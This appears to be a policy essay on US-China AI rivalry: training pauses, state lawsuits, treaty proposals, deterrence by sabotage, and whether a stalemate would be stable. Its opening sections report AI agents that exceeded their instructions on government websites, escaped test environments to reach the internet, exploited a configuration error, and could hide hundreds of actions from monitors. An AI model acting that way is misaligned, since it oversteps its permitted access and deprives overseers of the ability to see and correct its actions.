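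OpenAI paused some of its training twice. After the Hugging Face breach, it stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on models it planned to release. It announced the second pause in September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the agents gathered only public information, but in one case posted it elsewhere on the internet. A research model had also used a configuration error to get limited internet access that month.

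During the second pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its defences. The agents escaped from their test environments and reached the internet, and OpenAI says it repaired the flaws they had used. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. A pause of that length would use up only about 5 per cent of a seven-month US lead over China, but it is also short for an overhaul of this kind. In late October, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, said that an earlier review had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards on its released products, but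 that they had not verified the fixes.

The pauses are some evidence against the race model, in which a team never gives up speed while a rival is close behind. President Trump's reaction fits the model better. He told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot and would keep it that way. He treated rivalry with China as a reason to reject a slowdown, though a large lead could equally have been a reason to accept one.

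### What democratic oversight achieved

American institutions did respond. In August, fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November California sued the company, claiming that OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI had made only 27 such incidents public, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. It also alleges that in September OpenAI detected the research model's escape within minutes but let the training run continue for two more hours.

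No court has tested these claims, and the 80 losses of control were not necessarily all successful attacks. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. But if the figures are right, a state attorney general learned of more than 50 incidents that OpenAI had not made public, while the president was resisting a slowdown. This is an advantage of divided government, since a provincial official in China would find it much harder to sue a leading AI company against the national government's wishes.

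But all of this oversight came after the damage. Reporters and courts could do nothing about the warning signs in May, because only people inside OpenAI could see them. California also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, and employees were the only people who might have warned outsiders in time. The American political system seems to have mattered less for preventing accidents than whether someone had switched on the monitors.

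OpenAI has since begun a pilot programme that lets four outside groups examine its experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Their reviews could catch problems earlier than a lawsuit can. But Inc. Russia (2026) reports that one of the groups, Apollo Research, may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons.

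## The case for an agreement between AI powers

A country that slows down alone may lose its lead, but if it keeps racing, it may lose control of its AI. If the United States and China agreed to stop at the same point, both could be careful without falling behind, and neither political system would end up in charge of the world.

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, two bitter rivals each do four times better by taking full precautions together than by racing. People who strongly prefer democracy can also favour an agreement, because a democracy that wins may not stay democratic. Suppose a lasting democratic order is worth 100 points, a lasting autocratic one 40, and a world in which each power keeps its own system 70. If a dominant democracy has a 60 per cent chance of remaining one, its victory is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40, or 76. An autocratic victory is worth 40. At even odds the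 race is worth 58, compared with 70 for an agreement. Even if racing did not increase the risk of losing control of AI, the democracy would need a better than 83 per cent chance of winning for racing to be the better choice.

These numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on scoring the divided world at 70. Someone who scored it at 55 would choose to race if the chance of winning were above 42 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the agreement holds, and ensuring that is the main difficulty.

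### Limits, a joint project or a hotline

Under mutual limits, each country keeps its own AI companies but forbids them to go beyond an agreed point, such as a maximum amount of computation for training a model. Inspectors check that both sides comply. They must find any serious violation early enough for the other side to respond, but they can miss some small ones. Hardware makes this easier, since few factories can produce advanced chips and a large data centre is hard to hide, but software is much harder to inspect.

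A joint international project would replace the competing teams with a single one. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose one laboratory with the exclusive right to develop the most advanced AI, while its member states ban such work everywhere else. The members would therefore still need limits and inspections, and would also have to decide who directs the laboratory. The leading country would give up most of its lead, because foreign colleagues would learn what its researchers know and would keep that knowledge if the project later broke up.

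A channel for reporting incidents is meant to stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. It places no limits on either country. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant interviewed by VOA, thinks one likely use would be to report an AI agent that got into computers in the other country without permission. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and hire technical staff to run the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

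Suppose an American company's AI agents hacked a Chinese hospital. A quick call from Washington might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but American officials could pass on only what they knew. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face breach to connect it to one of its own models.

### A treaty in detail

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence until people knew how to build it safely. The institute is a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone.

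The proposed agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations (single steps of arithmetic), and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³. Developers could do runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations if they reported them in advance and accepted monitoring. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, so the 10²⁴ limit is about a twentieth of that. People could keep using existing models.

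Members would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into declared facilities. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, though developers usually get less in practice. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about four years to reach the ceiling. Somebody could hide that many chips in a basement, but they would be of little use for a forbidden training run.

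At the declared facilities, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the reported work on their own machines to check the results. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory. If members suspected a secret site, they could demand an inspection, and the treaty would protect employees who reported violations.

Members would normally begin enforcing the agreement with sanctions or an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage a project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, even in a country that had never joined. Small countries might believe this threat, but it is less believable against the United States or China, since both have nuclear weapons. If one of them cheated, the other's most realistic response would be to start racing again.

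A ceiling on computation would also become less effective over time, because developers keep finding more efficient methods. Epoch AI has estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls roughly threefold each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations three years from now would match one of 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations today, which is more than GPT-4's training used. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient or helps people to evade inspection. To detect such research, they suggest interviewing researchers and placing auditors inside organisations, but these measures could miss an idea written only in a notebook. They accept that technical progress could undermine their plan and that governments don't yet have the will to adopt it.

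### Why promises are hard to believe

Countries can fail to reach an agreement that would benefit both, even when each understands the other perfectly. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, explained one reason, known as the commitment problem, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). A state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise future restraint, because nobody will be able to hold it to the promise once it is stronger.

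Suppose two states are arguing over something worth 100 points. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and war would cost each of them 10 points, so each expects 40 points from fighting. Splitting the prize evenly is better for both. But if one of them will have much better AI next year, its chance of winning might rise to 90 per cent. It would then expect 80 points from a war and the weaker state would expect none, so the weaker state could get at most 20 points in a settlement. The weaker state does better by fighting now, when it expects 40. The other state may sincerely promise to keep to an even split, but next year it will have good reason to demand more.

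This is a serious problem for any plan in which one side gets far ahead and then shares the benefits, including the entente strategy. Mutual limits address it more directly because they stop the balance of power from shifting. But each side must still worry that the other will leave the agreement and sprint ahead. The United States has more computing power and would probably do better in an open sprint, so China has reason to fear one, while Americans have more reason to fear a secret Chinese project. Keeping chips in known buildings, open to inspectors, would help with both worries, because a government that expelled the inspectors would give its rival immediate warning.

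The leader would also lose more than the follower under an equal ceiling. It would give up the advantage it expected from its next models, while the follower would no longer have to catch up. It is therefore harder to win support for a low ceiling in Washington than in Beijing, at least while American companies are ahead.

### The Baruch Plan

The American attempt to put atomic energy under international control in 1946 ran into the same problem. That March, a group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspectors alone could not prevent a secret bomb, because peaceful and military atomic work were too similar. It proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous operations, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material.

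In June Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen for the task, presented a revised plan to the United Nations. He added punishments for violators and proposed that no country be able to veto them. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had, but only after the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries outlaw and destroy atomic weapons first and work out the controls afterwards.

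Each order required one side to take most of the risk. Under Baruch's order, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs, and American scientists would have known how to make more if the arrangement collapsed. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its main military advantage and then hoped that Stalin would let inspectors in.

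Neither government did much to reassure the other. The United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini in July, during the negotiations. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and his spies had obtained details of the American design. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Without Soviet support the plan had no real prospect, since the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

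Political systems probably made this failure more likely. Foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union would have seen prison camps and learned how weak the country was after the war, whereas the United States was already fairly open. But democratic politics made agreement harder too, because many members of Congress did not want to share atomic secrets with anyone. Stalin might well have rejected any plan that stopped him from getting a bomb.

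### Whether political systems affect the odds

In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), Fearon argued that democracies may find it easier to convince others that they mean what they say. Voters may punish a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down, and Fearon called this punishment an audience cost. A leader who risks losing office is less likely to bluff, so foreign governments have more reason to take the threat seriously. The same reasoning could apply to a public promise.

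Jessica Weeks tested whether autocracies lack this advantage in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), which compares how often countries resisted when another state threatened or used force against them. They resisted most autocracies about as often as democracies. The main exceptions, which met more resistance, were monarchies, new regimes and states under one person's control. Weeks argues that senior officials can punish an autocrat for backing down, much as voters punish a president, if the officials can act together and other countries know they can. In 1964, for example, Soviet leaders removed Nikita Khrushchev, two years after he had backed down over missiles in Cuba.

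A one-party state can therefore make believable commitments, but China has become more like the exceptions. Xi removed the presidency's term limit in 2018, and Victor Shih thinks nobody in Xi's inner circle would dare to argue with him. If so, few people could punish him for breaking an agreement. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, doubt that audience costs matter much even in democracies. They found that leaders seldom make threats so clear that they can't back down, and that the public tends to care more about whether a policy is good than whether it is consistent.

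Elections can make a country's promises less reliable, because voters can replace the leader who made them. President Obama agreed to limits on Iran's nuclear programme in 2015, and President Trump abandoned the deal in 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to it. In *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) found that democracies were less likely than other states to honour their alliances when war came. An American president can make a deal harder to abandon by turning it into a treaty, but that requires a two-thirds Senate vote, and later presidents have withdrawn from treaties too.

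Inspections may matter more than either of these effects. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, and secretly ran an enormous germ-weapons programme that foreign governments learned about largely from defectors. In 1987 the Soviet Union and the United States signed a treaty on medium-range missiles that allowed inspections, and they destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. The difference had other causes too, since Mikhail Gorbachev was less hostile than his predecessors and wanted better relations. But the missile treaty shows that a democracy and an autocracy can carry out a demanding agreement when each can check on the other.

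### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The talks went badly. The Los Angeles Times, citing four people who attended, reports that the Chinese officials dismissed American fears of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

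Biden and Xi agreed in Peru in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The principle was useful, but it covered only one decision, and neither side offered the other a way to check compliance.

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but found that it didn't seem particularly interested. This is an example of an election interrupting a policy. Interest returned in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, alarmed both governments. Officials discussed an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. The visit produced an agreement to build what the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", but the leaders did not agree on a channel until September.

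Just before Xi came to Washington that month, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, as Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports. The two governments held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman who announced several points of agreement on trade but named no result on AI.

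By 26 September both governments had announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The White House promised another exchange by November, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) interpreted as the leaders' next meeting. The article also reported that the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, still called the subject artificial intelligence. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

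In a November speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings, and that he expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Comparing tests could be more valuable than the channel, since better tests might prevent incidents, but it doesn't commit anyone to use them.

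Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement he described covers far more than the 2024 nuclear accord but is much vaguer. He didn't say what counts as a major operation or as human involvement, which could mean only that an officer spends ten seconds approving a list of targets.

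VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the two governments left this understanding out of every written statement they released after the talks. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both wanted at least minimal safeguards on AI, but when asked what those would be, he said they hadn't got into definitions, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports. China's foreign ministry gave no details or timetable, according to the Reuters analysis *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

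Trump also told Xi that their countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. That assurance is a weak basis for a long-term agreement because Trump's term ends in January 2029.

As of early December 2026, Trump and Xi are likely to meet next at the G20 summit. Leaders will gather at Trump's Doral resort near Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026), and Trump says that Xi will attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). Trade will leave them less time for AI, since the two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January.

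The United States and China have a channel, a dialogue and some statements about human control, but no agreed limits on what anyone may build. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the two governments can agree on. He thinks cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

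### The chip rule of 16 November

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. Suppliers now need an American licence to provide such chips to any data centre in the world that will give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the threshold as about 750 H100s. The rule can also apply to chips a data centre already has if it later starts serving such customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, because the US government thinks buyers there might pass them on.

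Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule took effect on 19 November. Trump and Xi met the same day, but the timing may have had more to do with American politics than with the summit. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) says the Commerce Department was under pressure after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

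Chinese officials have complained about export controls since the Geneva talks, and the new rule gives them another reason to suspect that American talk of safety is a way to hold China back. The Treasury also helped write the rule, and its secretary, Bessent, speaks for the American side in the AI dialogue. Bessent sees no contradiction, and says American laboratories should keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump said after the trip that the two countries could set up safeguards together, but also that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). In the same article, Cui Fan, a Chinese economist, concludes that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its advantage.

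The rule could still make a future agreement easier to verify. Exporters must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers, and inspectors would need similar information to find out who is training large models. The threshold would have to be far lower, though, because 750 H100s running at half their peak speed could reach Scher and colleagues' ceiling in about a month.

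The United States could also offer to relax its export controls if China accepted inspections, for instance by selling China chips for use only in monitored data centres. That offer will lose value as China learns to make better chips, though Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind.

### Would an agreement keep both governments in power?

An agreement that stopped either the United States or China from ruling the world would also leave each government in charge at home. The Communist Party would no longer have to fear a democratic coalition with far better AI, and the coalition would give up its hope of making the dominance democracies had after the Soviet collapse permanent. Two governments that shared control of the most powerful technology would also have a common interest in keeping it from everyone else. The deal might come at the expense of people in smaller countries. When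 Xi raised Taiwan in Shenzhen, Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. American governments have used similar words for decades, but a president could plausibly concede more in exchange for limits on AI.

Supporters of an agreement can reply that arms control has not kept governments in power before. When Western countries recognised Europe's existing borders in the 1975 Helsinki Accords, critics called it a gift to Moscow. Dissidents in the Soviet bloc then used the accords' human rights promises against their own rulers, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. Strict limits on AI, which a single dominant state would not face, might also delay the automated police and soldiers that could make a government almost impossible to overthrow.

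The strength of this reply depends on what the limits cover. Scher and colleagues would let governments keep using existing models, which can already help a censor read far more messages than human staff could. Under a joint project, each member might get superintelligence and use it against its own people. Negotiators could try to forbid using AI for repression, but the Communist Party would be very unlikely to let foreign inspectors check how it polices China.

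## The case for stalemate between AI powers

The United States and China could fail to agree on limits and still stay close enough that neither can dominate the other. Each would keep its own political system, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for more than forty years. This outcome may be better than a victory for either side, though few people would choose it first.

### Why divided power might be safer

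The main argument for stalemate is that it makes it less likely that the whole world will be stuck with the same mistake. Suppose any political system has a 20 per cent chance of making a terrible, permanent mistake, such as deciding that conscious computer programs don't matter. If one system rules the world, there is a 20 per cent chance that everyone has to live with the mistake. If two powers each rule half the world and decide independently, the chance that both get it wrong is only 4 per cent.

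But the expected damage is the same, because there is also a 32 per cent chance that exactly one of them gets it wrong. Dividing the world therefore helps only if avoiding the worst case is especially valuable, or if the half that got it right can help the other half.

A rival power can help another state's people by taking them in. About 2.7 million people left East Germany between its founding in 1949 and August 1961, when its government began building the Berlin Wall to stop them. In September 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, thousands more East Germans left that way, and the Wall fell two months later. People who wanted to escape a world government would have nowhere to go.

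A successful neighbour also gives people something to compare their own country with. Deng Xiaoping visited Japan and Singapore in the autumn of 1978, just before he began opening China's economy, and saw how far ahead they were. A ruler without neighbours could more easily believe, and tell his people, that nothing better was possible.

By the same arithmetic, a stalemate increases the risk from mistakes that cross borders. If each of two powers independently has a 20 per cent chance of losing control of an AI system that then spreads everywhere, the chance that at least one does is 36 per cent. Two powers can also fight each other. So although a stalemate protects well against bad government, it does little to prevent loss of control or war unless something also stops the two powers from racing.

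### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that fear of sabotage could produce a stalemate between AI powers. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who took out the "AI War" advertisement.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that no state could trust a rival's promise not to use superintelligence against it. A state that saw a rival getting close would therefore try to sabotage the project before it succeeded. If both sides expected this, neither would try to build superintelligence alone. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear balance in which each side could destroy the other even after a surprise attack.

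Their main example of something worth deterring is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. A state that detected one in a rival country might begin by secretly sabotaging training runs. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the rival a chance to stop. To make mistakes less likely, the two states would explain in advance what would provoke them, build data centres far from cities and accept some inspection.

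*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that the world may end up by default in a stalemate where countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. Precedents include the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's atomic programme and American cyber-operations against Iran and North Korea. But none of the targeted countries could hurt its attacker as badly as the United States and China can hurt each other.

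Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how, with a formula for the smallest prize that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before the enemy can use them, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is the cost of attacking. If D is 100 and I is 1, a strike with a 50 per cent chance of success is worthwhile only for a prize above 102. If the chance of success falls to 10 per cent, the prize must be above 910. Submarines and hidden missiles keep π low, so each side can wait rather than strike first.

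In the paper's model of an AGI race, the follower can't safely wait, because if the leader's AI works as intended, the leader dominates and the follower can't retaliate, and if it doesn't, both are ruined. A threat can therefore help only if the follower can carry it out before the leader finishes, so the follower would have to act on a forecast.

### What each side must see

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers drafted the treaty in the previous section, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025). There must be a red line that a rival has to cross on the way to superintelligence, and others must be able to monitor it and communicate it clearly. The state making the threat must be able and willing to carry it out. The rival must stand to lose more than it would gain, and its leaders must respond to incentives.

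Monitoring may be the hardest of these. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better training method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that had needed much less hardware than leading American ones. Research spread over many laboratories is also harder to watch.

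A state might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, and attack. It might also miss a real breakthrough until it was too late. Fear of missing a breakthrough makes a mistaken attack more likely, and since each side knows this about the other, each has some reason to strike first. Spying makes matters worse, because an agent who can monitor a laboratory can usually steal from it too.

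MIRI adds that AI's contribution to research grows smoothly, so there may never be a point when an attack is clearly justified. Inspectors would help, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to persuade a rival to admit them. MIRI calls this circular, because the state making the threat would need inspectors to know when to carry it out. MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place.

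Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that, in most projections, an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough for a rival to respond. They also argue that a red line can deter rivals even if it is vague. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested that threshold by taking down the American power grid.

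That example shows a state can be vague about what it will tolerate, but it doesn't help much with monitoring. Everyone would know if the grid went down, while a data centre running a recursion might look from outside like any other busy data centre.

### What each side must threaten and believe

China might see the danger and still not dare to act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

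It is also unclear how much sabotage would achieve. MIRI reports that the Stuxnet worm probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached, and Israel and the United States still bombed Iran's nuclear sites some fifteen years later, in June 2025. In a model of missile strikes on data centres and chip factories, an attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by three years at most. The attacker would have to hit several dozen targets, and the other government could make up much of the loss by giving its surviving chips to its best company.

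Cyberattacks are less provocative than missile strikes, but AI may make cyberattacks easier to block. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if covert sabotage fails, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

Even a believable threat may not change a rival's behaviour. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state loses about as much by stopping its own AI programme as by having it wrecked, so it might as well carry on and hope the programme survives. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is still useful. A rival that carries on must spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which slows it down, and it may choose less alarming methods. If it refuses to explain itself, other states learn something about its intentions.

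Their reply on escalation is better. They say that frightened states will consider attacking each other's AI projects whether or not anyone writes rules for it, so critics should compare the plan with unplanned sabotage, not with peace. This is fair, but announcing the rules could make an attack on a data centre seem normal when most governments would otherwise have considered it unthinkable.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimates the probability of each main claim, assuming that the United States leads. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 per cent chance that China will then delay the American effort by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen.

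A six-month delay would use up most of the current American lead, but it is very short compared with the centuries at issue here. Hendrycks and Khoja want the arrangement to last only for some years, until states can move to a system with better verification. Deterrence by sabotage might therefore start a stalemate, but something else would have to sustain it.

### What a stalemate would cost

The threat of sabotage deters only while AI projects stay vulnerable. Delaney notes that people who want this kind of balance should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, because it would make a rival's projects harder to watch and disrupt. Aschenbrenner wants tight security so that China can't steal the American lead. The United States can't fully follow both pieces of advice, and weak security would also help criminals.

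Like an agreement, a stalemate would leave the Communist Party in power. Wildeford and Delaney point out that accepting a stalemate could mean giving up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic.

There may be less dangerous ways to keep a balance. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also emphasises resilience. A country that could survive a rival's reaching AGI first would have less reason to race or attack, just as a nuclear power has less reason to strike first if its hidden missiles would survive an attack. This works only if the rival's lead doesn't grow into dominance.

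### Whether competition would make the systems alike

If a stalemate lasted for generations, small advantages would add up. Two rival powers might start with economies of the same size. One government lets AI systems approve factories, mines and weapons without hearings or court review, and its economy grows by 6 per cent a year. The other keeps hearings and court review, and its economy grows by 5 per cent. After 73 years, the first economy would be about twice as large as the second.

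If the faster state drops its safeguards, the slower one may feel that it has to do the same. It might then lengthen working hours or give up privacy because its rival has, not because its citizens want to. Allan Dafoe, founder of the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls this danger "value erosion" in *AI Governance* (2020). Realists think rivalry makes states behave alike abroad, but here it would also make them alike at home, and a democracy could end up differing from an autocracy mainly in name.

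The political scientist Harold Lasswell made a similar prediction in *The Garrison State* (1941), fearing that constant danger would put specialists in violence in charge everywhere. The Cold War was a long test of this idea, and the American record was mixed. The government investigated the loyalty of millions of employees, and the FBI wiretapped Martin Luther King. But competition also helped extend freedom. In 1952 the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that racial segregation aided Communist propaganda, and the court ruled against segregated schools two years later.

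Aaron Friedberg argues in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) that Americans' dislike of taxes and central control kept their government from directing the whole economy, and that this helped them win the Cold War. In the mid-1980s the United States spent about 6 per cent of its national income on defence, while the CIA put the Soviet figure at 15 to 17 per cent. After forty years of rivalry, the two systems were still very different, and the freer one was stronger.

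Freedom helped the United States compete partly because it encouraged people to do useful work and develop new ideas. AI might change this, because a state whose machines did the work and produced the ideas would gain much less from keeping its people free. Competition could then push states steadily towards autocracy.

How hard competition pushes states to grow depends on what happens to a state that falls behind. South Korea's economy is about sixty times as large as North Korea's, yet North Korea has survived because an attacker would suffer extremely heavy losses. Strong defences that protect a terrible government could equally protect a democracy that chose to grow more slowly. A stalemate is therefore much safer for freedom if the weaker state can count on surviving even when it falls behind.

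### What the Cold War tested

It can be hard to tell who is winning a long contest. In the 1961 edition of his textbook *Economics*, Paul Samuelson suggested that the Soviet economy might overtake the American one as early as 1984. Later editions postponed the date. By the time the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it was far behind the United States in computers and consumer goods, and its allies in Eastern Europe had already abandoned its system.

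The Soviet collapse is weaker evidence for democracy than it looks. The United States started richer and had richer allies, oil prices collapsed in 1986, and a different Soviet leader might have used force to hold the country together. Divided Germany is a better comparison, since both halves began with much the same people and culture. In 1991, just after reunification, an eastern worker produced about a third as much as a western one.

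But the two Germanies differed in their economies as well as their governments. East Germany had one-party rule and central planning, while West Germany had elections and markets. Since Deng's reforms, China has combined one-party rule with markets, and it has done far better than the Soviet Union did. Central planning probably caused much of the Soviet failure. A Chinese government that kept its markets would avoid many of those problems, and advanced AI might make planning work better.

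### Could AI make planning work?

Economists argued about planning for decades in the economic calculation debate. Ludwig von Mises began it in 1920 by claiming that without markets in machines and materials, socialist planners would have no real prices, and so no way to tell whether a railway was worth the steel it used. Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could set prices themselves, raising them for goods in shortage and lowering them for goods in surplus.

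Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that this missed the main problem, which is that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people. A shipper knows which boat will leave half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is about to fail. No planner could collect all of this before it went out of date, but prices can pass on the part that matters. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it without needing to know why.

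Computers revived the case for central planning. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange wrote that a computer could now solve his equations in less than a second, and treated the market as an old-fashioned calculating device. The historian Yuval Noah Harari went further in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018). He suggested that gathering all information in one place, which handicapped autocracies in the twentieth century, might become an advantage in the twenty-first, because AI improves with more data.

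Advanced AI could answer part of Hayek's objection. Sensors could report on the machine, and an AI system could talk to the foreman and all the other workers every morning. It might notice patterns that the foreman couldn't put into words.

One reply is that the economy would also change faster as the planners improved, because firms and households would use AI to design new products, change suppliers and react to each other far faster than they do now. A reader of the October 2025 post in favour of an American lead raised this possibility. According to Cosma Shalizi's essay *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), the computation needed to find the best plan with standard methods grows roughly as the number of products to the power of 3.5, so ten times as many products would take about 3,200 times as much computation. A superintelligent planner might find good shortcuts,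 but it would be planning for an economy full of systems nearly as capable as itself.

Another reader answered that every firm could run a copy of the central AI, or an AI that shared its goals. Managers would then have no reason to lie to the planner, as Soviet managers did when they hid spare capacity to get easier targets. This would remove a serious weakness of planning. But the copies could also share mistaken beliefs, so an error that would bankrupt one company in a market could spread through the whole economy. People would also still have reasons to lie. A citizen who knows the state reads every message may tell the state's AI whatever seems safe.

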